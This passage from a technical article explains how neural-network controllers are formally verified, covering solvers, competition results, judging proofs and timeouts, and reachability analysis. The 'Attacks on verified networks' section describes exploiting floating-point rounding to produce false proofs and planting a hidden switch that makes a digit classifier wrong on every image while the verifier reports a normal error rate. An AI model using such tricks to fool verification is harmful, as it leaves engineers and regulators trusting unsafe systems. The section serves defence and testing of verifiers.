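3. Find a node whose output does not match its sum, change one of the two to fit, and repair the rest with simplex.
4. If the same node keeps failing, split it into an active and an inactive case.

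For controller A, a violation requires t to be at least 0.05. The solver might begin with both inputs at zero, h₁ = 0.05 and the other outputs at zero. The first node's sum is then −1.19, so its output should be zero, not 0.05. The solver can fix this by raising the sum to 0.05, which moves z to 1.24. The other two sums are then −0.01 and −0.07, so their outputs of zero are correct, and the solver has found a violation (a tie) without splitting.

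For controller B, t would have to be at least 0.1. Setting h₁ to 0.1 moves z to 1.29, but h₂ must then be 0.04, which lowers t to 0.02. Raising h₁ further raises h₂ by the same amount, and t subtracts h₂ twice, so t falls. The repairs can never succeed, so the solver has to split the problem into cases until every case ends in a contradiction.

Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex could leave many ReLUs unsplit, which shrank the search considerably. Earlier dedicated tools had only verified networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

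**Mixed-integer programming** describes each undecided node with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u · δ, h ≤ a − l · (1 − δ)

These inequalities force h to equal a if δ is 1 and zero if δ is 0. An optimiser such as Gurobi can then minimise the margin directly. It starts by allowing δ to be a fraction. For controller A, this gives −17.75, the same as the best linear bound. It then branches on δ until the minimum is exact.

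The advantage of this method is that mature software returns the exact lowest margin and a point where it occurs. The method slows down as the number of undecided nodes grows, and Gurobi needs a licence. The method also depends on tight values of l and u in the inequalities, so α,β-CROWN calculates them with its own bounding procedure before it passes small networks to the optimiser.

Mixed-integer tools did well in the early competitions. The research group SAIL (2020) reported that both tools it entered in the first one, VENUS and VeriNet, were among the best on several benchmarks. VENUS used mixed-integer programming, while VeriNet propagated symbolic intervals, which are related to linear bounds. Since then, tools that combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors have taken the lead, according to Ladner and colleagues for 2026 and Kaulen and colleagues for the year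 before.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses another idea from logic solvers. When a combination of node states leads to a contradiction, it records the reason and never tries that combination again. In the small example, two recorded facts would exclude all four impossible cases: the second node is never active without the first, and the third is never active without the second.

### Sets of inputs and outputs

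Another family of tools calculates the set of all outputs the network can produce for inputs in the region and checks whether any of them are forbidden. The tools differ in the shapes they use to represent this set.

A **zonotope** is the set of points formed by adding multiples of fixed vectors to a centre, with each multiplier between −1 and 1. The vehicle's danger zone is the zonotope x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, with multipliers e₁ and e₂. A linear layer turns one zonotope exactly into another. At an undecided ReLU, the tool encloses the output between two parallel lines and adds a new multiplier to cover the gap between them. For the first node, these lines are 0.405z and 0.405z − 0.482. In the formula for t, the slopes of the three nodes happen to cancel, and t is again at most 0.9375.

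The slope of the lower of the two parallel lines is only one of those α-CROWN could choose, so optimised linear bounds can be tighter than zonotope bounds. Zonotopes are attractive because they are fast. A single pass through the network describes all the scores together, and graphics processors can handle many zonotopes at once. CORA and PyRAT use them.

A **star set** adds linear conditions on the multiples, so it can be split exactly at each ReLU into an active and an inactive part. This divides the vehicle's zone into four stars, one for each row of the table above. For controller A, the tool can then return the entire strip between z = 1.24 and z = 1.26 instead of a single counterexample. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can construct and display the complete set of violations, which helps people judge how serious a fault is. The set of outputs is also the natural starting point for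 following the machine over several steps.

With the exact method, the number of stars can double at every undecided node, so NNV first runs random simulations, then tries two approximate methods, and uses exact stars only if both approximations fail. nnenum, from Stony Brook University, also combines exact stars with approximations that take less computation.

### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but deciding whether one exists is in general as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions.

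The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark turns a 3-SAT puzzle with v variables and c conditions into a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden nodes. The inputs that violate the property being verified are the puzzle's solutions.

Whether all NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time is an open question (P versus NP). If P and NP differ, no complete verifier can run in polynomial time on every network. NP-completeness does not imply that verification needs exponential time. It also concerns only the worst case, and a particular controller may be much easier to verify. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which have up to 100 variables, within a limit of about 100 seconds per problem.

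### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Reluplex took anywhere from seconds to days on the ACAS Xu questions, and some runs never finished. The yearly competition now includes 186 of these questions, covering Properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and six other properties on one network each. Each tool has 116 seconds per question, which keeps the total just under the six-hour limit.

| Tool | Main approach | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
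|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 186 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | Mixture of methods | – | 186 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 185 | 186 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 183 | 184 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning, bounds | 186 | 183 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 186 | 183 |
| Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | – | 179 |
| ACT | Branch and bound | – | 178 |
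| NNV | Star sets | 110 | 177 |
| n2v | Star sets, zonotopes | – | 118 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | – | 92 |

In both years, 139 of the properties held and 47 did not. Most of the violations concern Property 2, which forbids behaviour that Katz and colleagues had judged acceptable. In 2026, nnenum gave one incorrect answer and ACT gave three. Small differences between years mean little, because NeuralSAT settled three fewer questions the second time even though both reports list the same version.

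Verification times have fallen to seconds. In 2026 PyRAT proved Property 1 on each of the 45 networks in less than three seconds, and α,β-CROWN found most of the violations in about 0.3 seconds. Proving that N₃,₃ satisfies Property 2, one of the hardest cases left, took α,β-CROWN and PyRAT 13 seconds each, Vibecheck 18, NeuralSAT 43 and nnenum 67. None of the other tools finished in time. Faster hardware explains part of the drop from days to seconds since 2017, but far from all of it.

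ACAS Xu no longer separates the best tools, so the overall ranking depends on the other benchmarks. Each of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track is worth up to 100 points, and the best tool on each gets all 100. Within a benchmark, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. In the July 2026 results, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points and settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and settled 3,108, ahead of PyRAT (1,814 points) and NeuralSAT (1,726).

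Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck, which took second place, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines most of the methods described above. Building a competitive verifier evidently no longer takes a team many years, although Wehbe and Bak had long experience to draw on, including Bak's work on nnenum, which he wrote.

### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Another network, part of a stability check for a drone controller, had 275 weights, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 of its questions. PyRAT settled eight and proved none of the properties. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the tools had about 20 minutes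 per question for VGG-16 and less than half a minute for the small network. But the VGG-16 questions allow only slight changes to one photograph, while the drone questions cover whole regions of possible states.

A wider zone is harder to verify because it leaves more nodes undecided. SuperSimple shows this clearly because it tries linear bounds once and never splits. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 instances of Properties 3 and 4, which have narrow zones with the intruder almost straight ahead. It proved nothing else, including any of the 45 instances of Property 1, whose zone includes every angle. Engineers can divide a wide zone into parts and submit each one separately, though a good verifier does much the same automatically.

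**The number of inputs** determines whether dividing the zone is practical. Halving every range of a five-input zone produces 32 boxes. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving all of their ranges would produce 2^3,072 boxes, so tools have to split on ReLU nodes instead. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 questions about classifiers that take photographs of this size and have up to 3.8 million weights.

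Camera-based controllers can avoid this problem if a generator network replaces the camera, as in the runway study by Katz, Corso and colleagues. One benchmark uses the study's combined generator and controller network, which has four inputs and about 203,000 weights. Eight verifiers settled all 60 of the benchmark's questions.

**Undecided nodes** make proofs harder even if the network's behaviour stays the same. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its nodes can change state within the zone, without altering its outputs. Bright proved 133 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, but only 58 of 96 on a benchmark that mixes such rewritten networks with their originals. Bright and several others still found all 24 violations. A search for counterexamples only runs the network, so the number of undecided nodes doesn't affect it.

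Other kinds of nodes can hinder verification more than size does. The competition includes two small vision transformers, which multiply values computed from the inputs by one another as well as by fixed weights. They have fewer than 80,000 weights, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of 200 questions about them. No tool proved any property of three traffic-sign classifiers whose nodes output only −1 or 1, though α,β-CROWN found violations for 36 of the 45 questions.

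The tools also have different strengths. On a benchmark of difficult image classifiers, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 questions and Vibecheck 33, but one counterexample was found only by Vibecheck, after four seconds. If one verifier runs out of time, it is worth trying another before giving up or buying more computing time.

### Training for easier verification

Controller B's three hidden nodes do nothing useful in the danger zone. A network that always scored *brake* at 1 and *accelerate* at 0 would issue the same commands there, and interval bounds would prove its safety at once. Nothing in ordinary training favors the simpler network, because training evaluates the controller only on individual examples.

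Certified training calculates bounds over a small box around each training example and penalises the network if the lowest possible margin in the box is too small. This moves the weights towards values for which even crude bounds are tight. An engineer could apply the same penalty to the danger zone, so that the controller learns to obey the rule in a way that a verifier can confirm.

Certified training usually makes a network less accurate, and it does not guarantee that every proof will be easy. The 2026 competition has a benchmark of six image classifiers trained this way. Before selecting the benchmark's questions, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, or 5%.

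The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is safer. Two of the six networks classify the same photographs and should tolerate the same small changes to them. α,β-CROWN proved that the narrower one classifies 66.0% of the images correctly under all permitted changes, and the wider one 60.3%. But it timed out on 6.6% of the images for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one, so the true figures could be as high as 72.6% and 74.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust.

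## Judging a reported pass, proof or timeout

The person who approves a controller often has not run the checks and sees only a short result such as "violated", "timeout" or "holds". A reported violation is the easiest of these to confirm.

### Replaying a counterexample

A run to confirm a counterexample should use the deployed code on the deployed hardware, including the input scaling and the rule that picks a command, because the verifier usually analyses only the network file. It also helps to convert the input back to physical units and check that it lies in the danger zone and can occur in practice.

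Most counterexamples have margins too far from zero for rounding error to change their sign. Controller A's margin at 22.5 m and 11.25 m/s, for example, is −0.2. But a solver can also return a point on the edge of the faulty strip, at z = 1.24, where the exact margin is zero. Rounding during the calculation can make the computed margin there slightly positive or negative, and the sign may differ between machines.

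This happened in the 2025 verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, first strictly and then with a tolerance of 0.000001 for counterexamples that narrowly fail. The tolerance admits more counterexamples, so more "holds" verdicts count as incorrect. These are the counts for every tool except the sampling tool SobolBox:

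| Tool | Incorrect, strict | Incorrect, with tolerance | Benchmark behind the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | – |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom (indoor objects) |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR100 (photographs) |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |

Under the strict scoring, NNV got credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 violations on the same 200 CIFAR100 questions, so contradictory answers were both counted as correct on at least 19 of them. Some of NNV's verdicts may come from a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A results file that lists these verdicts as "holds" does not show that they are weaker than proofs.

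A counterexample that falls short of a violation by a millionth on replay is still a concern, because the controller is very close to issuing the forbidden command. A short gradient search from that point may find a clearer violation. For controller A, for example, raising both scaled inputs by 0.005 moves z from 1.24 to 1.25 and lowers the margin from zero to −0.2.

### Timeouts

A timeout is no evidence that a property holds or that it is violated. In the 2025 results, NNV left 76 ACAS Xu questions open, and the property held in 68 of them. On a benchmark of image classifiers, nnenum left 157 questions open, and the property was violated in at least 127 of them.

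A run that times out can still be useful. A verifier that splits the danger zone into pieces and checks each one may have proved the rule on most of the zone before time ran out. If the tool can list the pieces it settled, engineers can concentrate on the rest. If it searched for counterexamples first, that search provides as much evidence as a sweep with the same number of points.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

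A "holds" verdict applies only to the property as written and to one network file. If engineers retrain the network or convert it to a shorter number format, they need a new proof. Even if the network is unchanged, the verifier may have analysed a slightly different calculation from the one the controller performs.

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the controller rounds its results to floating-point numbers. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart.

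Suppose controller B calculated its score for *brake* as

100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000

instead of storing the number 1. In real arithmetic nothing changes, and the proof that the margin is at least 0.4 remains valid. But a 32-bit computer that works from left to right rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000, so *brake* scores 0. The controller then accelerates in the 9% of the danger zone where *accelerate* scores above zero, and the two commands tie in most of the rest. If the computer does the subtraction first, *brake* scores 1 and the controller is safe. The result depends on the order of operations, which the network file doesn't fix.

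Calculating with more digits only moves the rounding problem to larger numbers. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰, which comes out as zero instead of 2020 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

Ordinary training rarely produces such extreme numbers. With the *brake* score stored as 1, 32-bit rounding changes controller B's margin by less than 0.0001, which is negligible against 0.4. Rounding matters when the lowest margin is close to zero or when someone has designed the network to exploit it.

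### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked the first weakness. They trained small image classifiers and used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to prove that slight changes to an image could not alter its classification. Their attack had three steps:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier only just proves the property.
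2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the margin closest to zero.
3. Make tiny random changes to that input, around 0.0000002 per pixel, until the running network misclassifies it.

The attack was tested on 64 images, each with five ways of computing the network's convolution layers on ordinary processors and graphics cards. It produced a counterexample to a "proved" property in 82 of the 320 cases. With Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, it succeeded in half of the 64 cases.

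The images were chosen to lie on the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the success rate is weak evidence about ordinary inputs. CROWN, which computes looser bounds, proved the property for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. Loose bounds leave some room for rounding errors, but only by accident, and Jia and Rinard also obtained false proofs from CROWN using specially constructed weights.

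Zombori and colleagues designed the network itself to mislead the verifier. They built a switch around a node that computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The running network adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1, but the solvers behind MIPVerify lost the 1 to rounding, so the verifier wrongly treated the switch as permanently off. The attack worked with three different solvers and every setting of the basic design that the team tried. Spreading the large weight ω over 20 or 50 layers made it less conspicuous and still worked in nearly all cases.

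The team then added the switch to a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network raised its answer by one, so that a 3 became a 4. The permitted changes were large enough to trigger the switch in every image, so the true error rate was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

The researchers defended against their own attack by changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. Accuracy stayed at 98.11%. In about half of the altered copies, the switch was permanently off. In a copy where it still worked, the verifier found a violation for 98.3% of the test images. The researchers recommend this defence only against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

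### Proofs that account for rounding

To allow for rounding errors, engineers could prove that *brake* always outscores *accelerate* by at least 0.01, rather than by any amount. Jia and Rinard object that this margin guarantees nothing by itself, because nobody has shown that the rounding errors are smaller.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that uses a slope bound L to prove that a classification cannot change within a distance ε of an input. The certifier's software was formally verified and used exact fractions, but it assumed that the network also used exact arithmetic, so it could issue false certificates for a network running in floating point. On three normally trained image classifiers, false certificates existed only for distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances used in practice, an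 attack on every certified test image found none.

Then he added a million to every node in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The attack now refuted 24 certificates for ordinary test images. With similar changes to a classifier of colour photographs, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

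A reserve is therefore probably enough for a controller that a team has trained itself by ordinary methods, but not for one from an untrusted supplier. It becomes a guarantee only when someone bounds the rounding error of the actual network. Murray's new certifier does this by requiring

margin > L · ε + E

where E is a proven limit on the effect of rounding throughout the region. It rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted. The cost was small for five of six networks. On the digit classifier, the share of images it certified fell from 95.74% to 95.50%. On the colour photographs it fell from 46% to 19%, or to 33% when the certifier also used measurements from a more precise run of the network. With 64-bit arithmetic there was no loss, and with 16-bit arithmetic it certified nothing.

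Most well-known verifiers make no allowance for rounding error. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV assume exact arithmetic both in the network and their own calculations. PyRAT rounds its own bounds outward, so its rounding errors cannot make them too narrow. ERAN can also allow for rounding in the network, but its 32-bit analysis proved almost nothing on four of the five networks in Murray's comparison.

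Another approach is to verify the program instead of the network file. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX files leave out too many implementation details, and treats the network as C code, which makes the order of operations explicit. Program verifiers that can analyse such code are still limited to small networks. Murray notes that they solve few of the problems in the paper's benchmark, whose largest network has 170,000 parameters. An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000, so size alone does not rule the method out for controllers.

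### Testing verifiers with known answers

Verifiers are complicated programs that also contain ordinary bugs, and comparing tools exposes only some of them. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) explains that most benchmarks have no known answers, so a false "holds" goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmark designers make their benchmarks harder by removing questions with easily found violations, but those are the questions most likely to reveal a false proof.

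SoundnessBench avoids this problem because every property in it has a violation. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported that 12 other properties hold, while CORA found none and reported that 18 hold. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The organisers marked a "holds" verdict wrong only if another tool's counterexample passed the replay, so under strict scoring they counted all 30 false verdicts as correct. They did not use the known answers, but plan to explore doing so.

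The logic puzzles in SAT ReLU also have known answers, half with a solution and half without. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT, nnenum and NNV left many unanswered but got none wrong. CORA's results on the two benchmarks show that a perfect score on one set of problems does not rule out false proofs on another.

Engineers can create a similar test from their own controller. Suppose a search on controller B finds an input with a margin of 0.4, and the engineers then ask the verifier to prove that the margin is always above 0.45. The correct answer is "violated", so if the verifier returns "holds", there is a fault in the verifier, the input scaling or the query. This test takes one extra run and is worth doing before relying on any proof.

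### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record its reasoning so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that people then only have to trust the checker, and don't need to verify the large, heavily optimised verifier.

Controller B's proof has two cases, depending on whether the second hidden node is active. A violation would require t ≥ 0.1. If the node is inactive, z is at most 1.25 and the linear bound on the first node gives t ≤ 0.048z. The recorded proof for this case is mainly the number 0.048, which the checker multiplies by 1.25 to get t ≤ 0.06, and it then confirms that this contradicts t ≥ 0.1. If the node is active, z is at least 1.25 and t ≤ 0.16 − 0.08z, which again gives t ≤ 0.06. The checker also has to confirm that the two linear bounds hold and that the cases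 cover the whole zone.

According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check such a contradiction grows in proportion to its size, and the result does not depend on the solver's numerical tolerances if the checker uses exact fractions. However, there may be many contradictions to check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a Marabou proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of nodes. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) makes proofs smaller by removing recorded steps that the final proof doesn't need.

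*PICID* (2025) reports that, for properties Marabou proved, producing proofs in a standard format for an outside checker took 1.18 to 1.6 times as long, on average, as producing them in Marabou's own format. The paper's verifier, also called PICID, uses its proofs to speed up the search and was faster than Marabou in most cases. The outside checker rejected PICID's proofs for two "holds" verdicts. In a third case, PICID reported "holds" although Marabou had found a violation, and the proof contained steps that the checker could not confirm. A proof with unconfirmed steps should count as unfinished.

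The checker can also be wrong. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it is exposed to rounding errors too. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker for network proofs that has itself been proven correct. Even a perfect checker confirms only the statement in the proof. If that statement assumes exact arithmetic, it may not hold for the running controller. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

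### What a proof leaves out

A common objection to formal verification is that it proves something about a model rather than the physical system. The proof for controller B covers distances from 10 to 30 m, but if the sensor reads 31 m when the obstacle is 29 m away, the controller receives an input outside that range. The formula also leaves out worn brakes, a dirty lens and obstacles that the sensor misses.

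The usual reply is that a proof moves the doubt from the network's behaviour to a set of assumptions that people can list and check one by one. The vancomycin controller by Sirman and colleagues is a good example. They proved that the drug concentration never exceeds the safe limit, however many doses the patient receives. The proof assumes that:

- the body behaves like a single well-mixed volume, although more accurate models exist
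- the patient is 18 to 89 years old and weighs 50 to 100 kg, with temperature and white blood cell count also within fixed ranges
- the concentration starts at or below the safe limit
- each dose has time to reach its peak before the next one
- Marabou's answer about the network is correct, since the larger proof imports it as an axiom

A doctor can judge the first four, and a proof checker or a second verifier can help with the last. This is an advantage over a network that only performed well in trials, because nobody knows what those good results depended on.

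But the reply is only partly convincing, because a list contains only the assumptions that somebody noticed. The vancomycin proof also depends on an accurate measurement of the drug concentration, but this assumption appears in none of its formulas. Tests on the physical system can reveal a missing assumption, so there is good reason to continue them after a proof.

Engineers can make some assumptions part of the proof. If the vehicle's sensors can be wrong by up to 1 m and 0.5 m/s, engineers can verify the rule for measured distances of 9 to 31 m and measured speeds of 4.5 to 15.5 m/s. Controller B passes because its margin is at least 0.4 for every value of z. The wider zone covers errors within those limits, but not a sensor that fails completely.

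### Aviation

Aviation is a demanding test of this kind of evidence because regulators must approve safety-critical aircraft functions before use. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the aerospace company Collins Aerospace published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*. Collins Aerospace cites it in a competition benchmark description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce. The company calls assessing a trained network's correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that the network has no "unintended functionalities". Clean test samples alone cannot establish this, because it is a claim about everything the network might do.

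The benchmark's networks use sensor readings taken over time to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Collins Aerospace defined three kinds of property. Robustness properties require the estimate to stay stable when some readings change by 5 to 40%. Monotonicity properties require it to move in the right direction when readings shift steadily. If-then properties require it to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges, much like a danger-zone rule.

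In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 62 questions, finding that 39 properties held and 23 did not. Current verifiers can evidently handle networks of this type, which have up to 262,000 parameters. Approval also requires somebody to justify the ranges, show that the network file matches the software on the aircraft and account for the sensors.

### Checklist

**No violation in test samples**

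- How many samples lay in the danger zone, from how many separate journeys or encounters, and what upper limit on the violation rate follows?
- Which parts of the zone had no samples?
- Did anyone use these samples for training or for choosing between versions?

**No violation in a sweep**

- How did the tester choose the points, and did the sweep include the corners and a gradient-guided search?
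- What was the lowest margin, and where was it?
- If the sweep supposedly proves the rule, is there a proven slope bound, or does the deployed controller round its inputs to exactly the values tested?

**A counterexample**

- Does the deployed code issue the forbidden command on the deployed hardware?
- Does the input lie in the danger zone in physical units, and can that state occur?
- If the margin is almost zero, does a short search nearby find a clearer violation?

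**A timeout or "unknown"**

- Which parts of the zone did the verifier settle before it stopped?
- Has anyone tried a different verifier or a smaller zone?
- Does the summary of results count the question as open, and not as a pass?

**"Holds"**

- Is the method sound, or does it rely on sampling or a probabilistic guarantee?
- Do the property, the units and the network file match the deployed controller?
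- What is the lowest proven margin, and has anyone bounded the rounding error for the deployed arithmetic?
- Does the same verifier answer "violated" when the property is deliberately made false?

**"Holds" with a checkable proof**

- Did a separate checker accept every step, without gaps?
- Does the checker use exact arithmetic, and has anyone proved it correct?
- Which assumptions about the sensors, the machine and its surroundings does the proof need, and who has checked each one?

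## From a single command to the whole trajectory

A controller can obey a danger-zone rule at every moment and still crash, because the command that makes the crash unavoidable may come well before the danger zone. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and its controller chooses between the two once a second. The rule forbids the command *accelerate* at any distance up to 30 m from an obstacle. The controller always brakes within 30 m and accelerates everywhere else. The table follows the car towards a stationary obstacle:

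| Time | Distance | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120 m | 28 m/s | 78.4 m | accelerate |
| 1 s | 91 m | 30 m/s | 90.0 m | accelerate |
| 2 s | 60 m | 32 m/s | 102.4 m | accelerate |
| 3 s | 27 m | 34 m/s | 115.6 m | brake |

After one second, the car could still stop 1 m short of the obstacle. It accelerates instead, and by the next decision nothing can prevent the crash. At 27 m it brakes, as the rule requires, and hits the obstacle at about 30 m/s. A verifier would correctly prove that this controller obeys the rule.

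A larger danger zone would catch the fault, but how large it must be depends on the car's speed, brakes and reaction time, none of which are in the network's weights. To check a closed-loop property, engineers have to analyse the network together with a model of how the car moves.

### Forward reachability

Forward reachability starts from a set of states and computes where the system can go from there:

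1. Bound the network's scores over the current set to find out which commands it can issue there.
2. Move the whole set through the equations of motion for one control period, once for each of those commands.
3. Check whether the new set touches a forbidden state, such as a collision.
4. Repeat from the new set.

Suppose the car starts anywhere between 118 and 122 m from the obstacle at 28 m/s. The controller accelerates at every distance in this range, so after one second the car is 89 to 93 m away at 30 m/s. After two seconds it is 58 to 62 m away, and after three it is 25 to 29 m away. The controller then brakes at every distance in the range, but one second later the computed distances are −6.5 to −2.5 m, so the car has hit the obstacle from every starting point.

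In harder problems, each computed set contains every state the system can be in and usually some that it can't. If no set contains a forbidden state, the system is safe up to the last step computed. If a set partly overlaps the forbidden states, the check is inconclusive, because the system may never reach any of the states in the overlap.

A set can also lie across the border between two commands. The tool then has to follow both, and the number of sets can double at every step. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, describes this problem for ACAS Xu. In its example, a tool that combines every set with every possible advisory has 781,250 sets after ten steps. If the tool tracks which advisory belongs to which set, it has 512.

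The verifiers NNV and nnenum each checked the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude in ten encounters, and both proved all ten safe. In each encounter, both speeds were fixed, the intruder flew straight, and the ownship could start anywhere in a rectangle of 10,000 by 400 feet. NNV took about 39 hours per encounter and nnenum less than three minutes, mainly because nnenum splits sets only where necessary and uses a faster method for computing the aircraft's motion.

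In two encounters, the two tools produced different advisories at one step, and in one of these the simulated ownship positions differed sideways by an average of 243 feet. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the tools calculate motion caused the disagreement. It did not affect the verdict because the ownship stayed far from the intruder in both versions, but it could in a closer encounter. The networks in the study also chose an advisory every two seconds, whereas ACAS Xu chooses one every second.

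### Why the computed set grows

Suppose a cruise controller has to hold 10 m/s and removes half of the remaining error each second. A car that starts between 8 and 12 m/s is between 9 and 11 m/s after one second, and the range keeps halving.

A tool that uses plain intervals finds that the controller changes the speed by between −1 and +1 m/s, adds this to the range of 8 to 12 m/s, and gets 7 to 13 m/s. This range is too wide because the tool doesn't track how the command depends on the speed. Only a car at 12 m/s slows down by 1 m/s, and only a car at 8 m/s speeds up by that much. After ten steps, the computed range is about 230 m/s wide, while the real one is 0.004 m/s wide.

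Boxes also grow when the real set turns, which can happen with anything that steers. This error is known as wrapping. To contain a square that has turned 45 degrees, a box has to be 1.41 times as wide as the square. If the tool then turns that box another 45 degrees, the next box is twice as wide as the original square. After eight turns, the real square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

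Splitting the starting set helps because the computation loses less precision at each step when the set is smaller. If the tool divides the cruise controller's starting range into 116 pieces, the computed range for each piece is still less than 2 m/s wide after ten steps. But the number of pieces multiplies with each additional state variable.

Another remedy is to keep formulas instead of ranges. If the tool records the change in speed as 5 − w/2, where w is the current speed, the new speed is 5 + w/2 and the computed range is exact. Tools for nonlinear systems similarly use polynomials, plus a term that covers the approximation error.

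### The 2026 ARCH competition

The yearly ARCH competition compares tools for closed-loop verification. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines the network bounds of α,β-CROWN with polynomial approximations of the motion. JuliaReach also approximates the motion with polynomials but uses zonotopes for the network. immrax specialises in very fast interval methods.

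One benchmark is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine small networks, one for each previous advisory. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The ownship must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten one-second steps. The pilot has some choice of acceleration under each advisory, and is assumed either always to pick the middle value or always to pick the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

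| Starting climb rate | Middle acceleration | Worst-case acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | safe | safe |
| −22.5 ft/s | safe | violated |
| −25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| −28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight results. JuliaReach analysed only the middle accelerations and got the same four answers, and immrax has no result for this benchmark.

The violations at the two fastest descents reveal little about the networks, because no controller could pass these two cases. At −28.5 ft/s, the ownship comes within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude after two seconds even if it immediately accelerates upward at a third of gravity, the strongest acceleration in the benchmark. The same is true at −25.5 ft/s for the closest starting positions. At −22.5 ft/s, that acceleration would keep the aircraft at least 105 feet apart vertically, so the result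 depends on the advisories and on how the pilot follows them. None of the violations is a near-collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

**Spacecraft docking** shows how a tool can fail on a controller that seems to work. The network steers a small spacecraft towards another for 40 seconds, and the permitted speed rises with distance:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

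with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. In CORA's simulations the spacecraft behaved stably, but the computed set exploded and the answer after 95 seconds was "unknown". JuliaReach also failed on the full problem, though it proved the rule after halving the range of starting velocities. CROWN-Reach and immrax list no result.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, but the starting set probably contributes too. At its nearest corner, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s, so even a slightly oversized set will cross the limit. Halving the starting velocities raises the margin between speed and limit from less than 0.01 m/s to about 0.2 m/s.

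On the other benchmarks, no tool is best throughout:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
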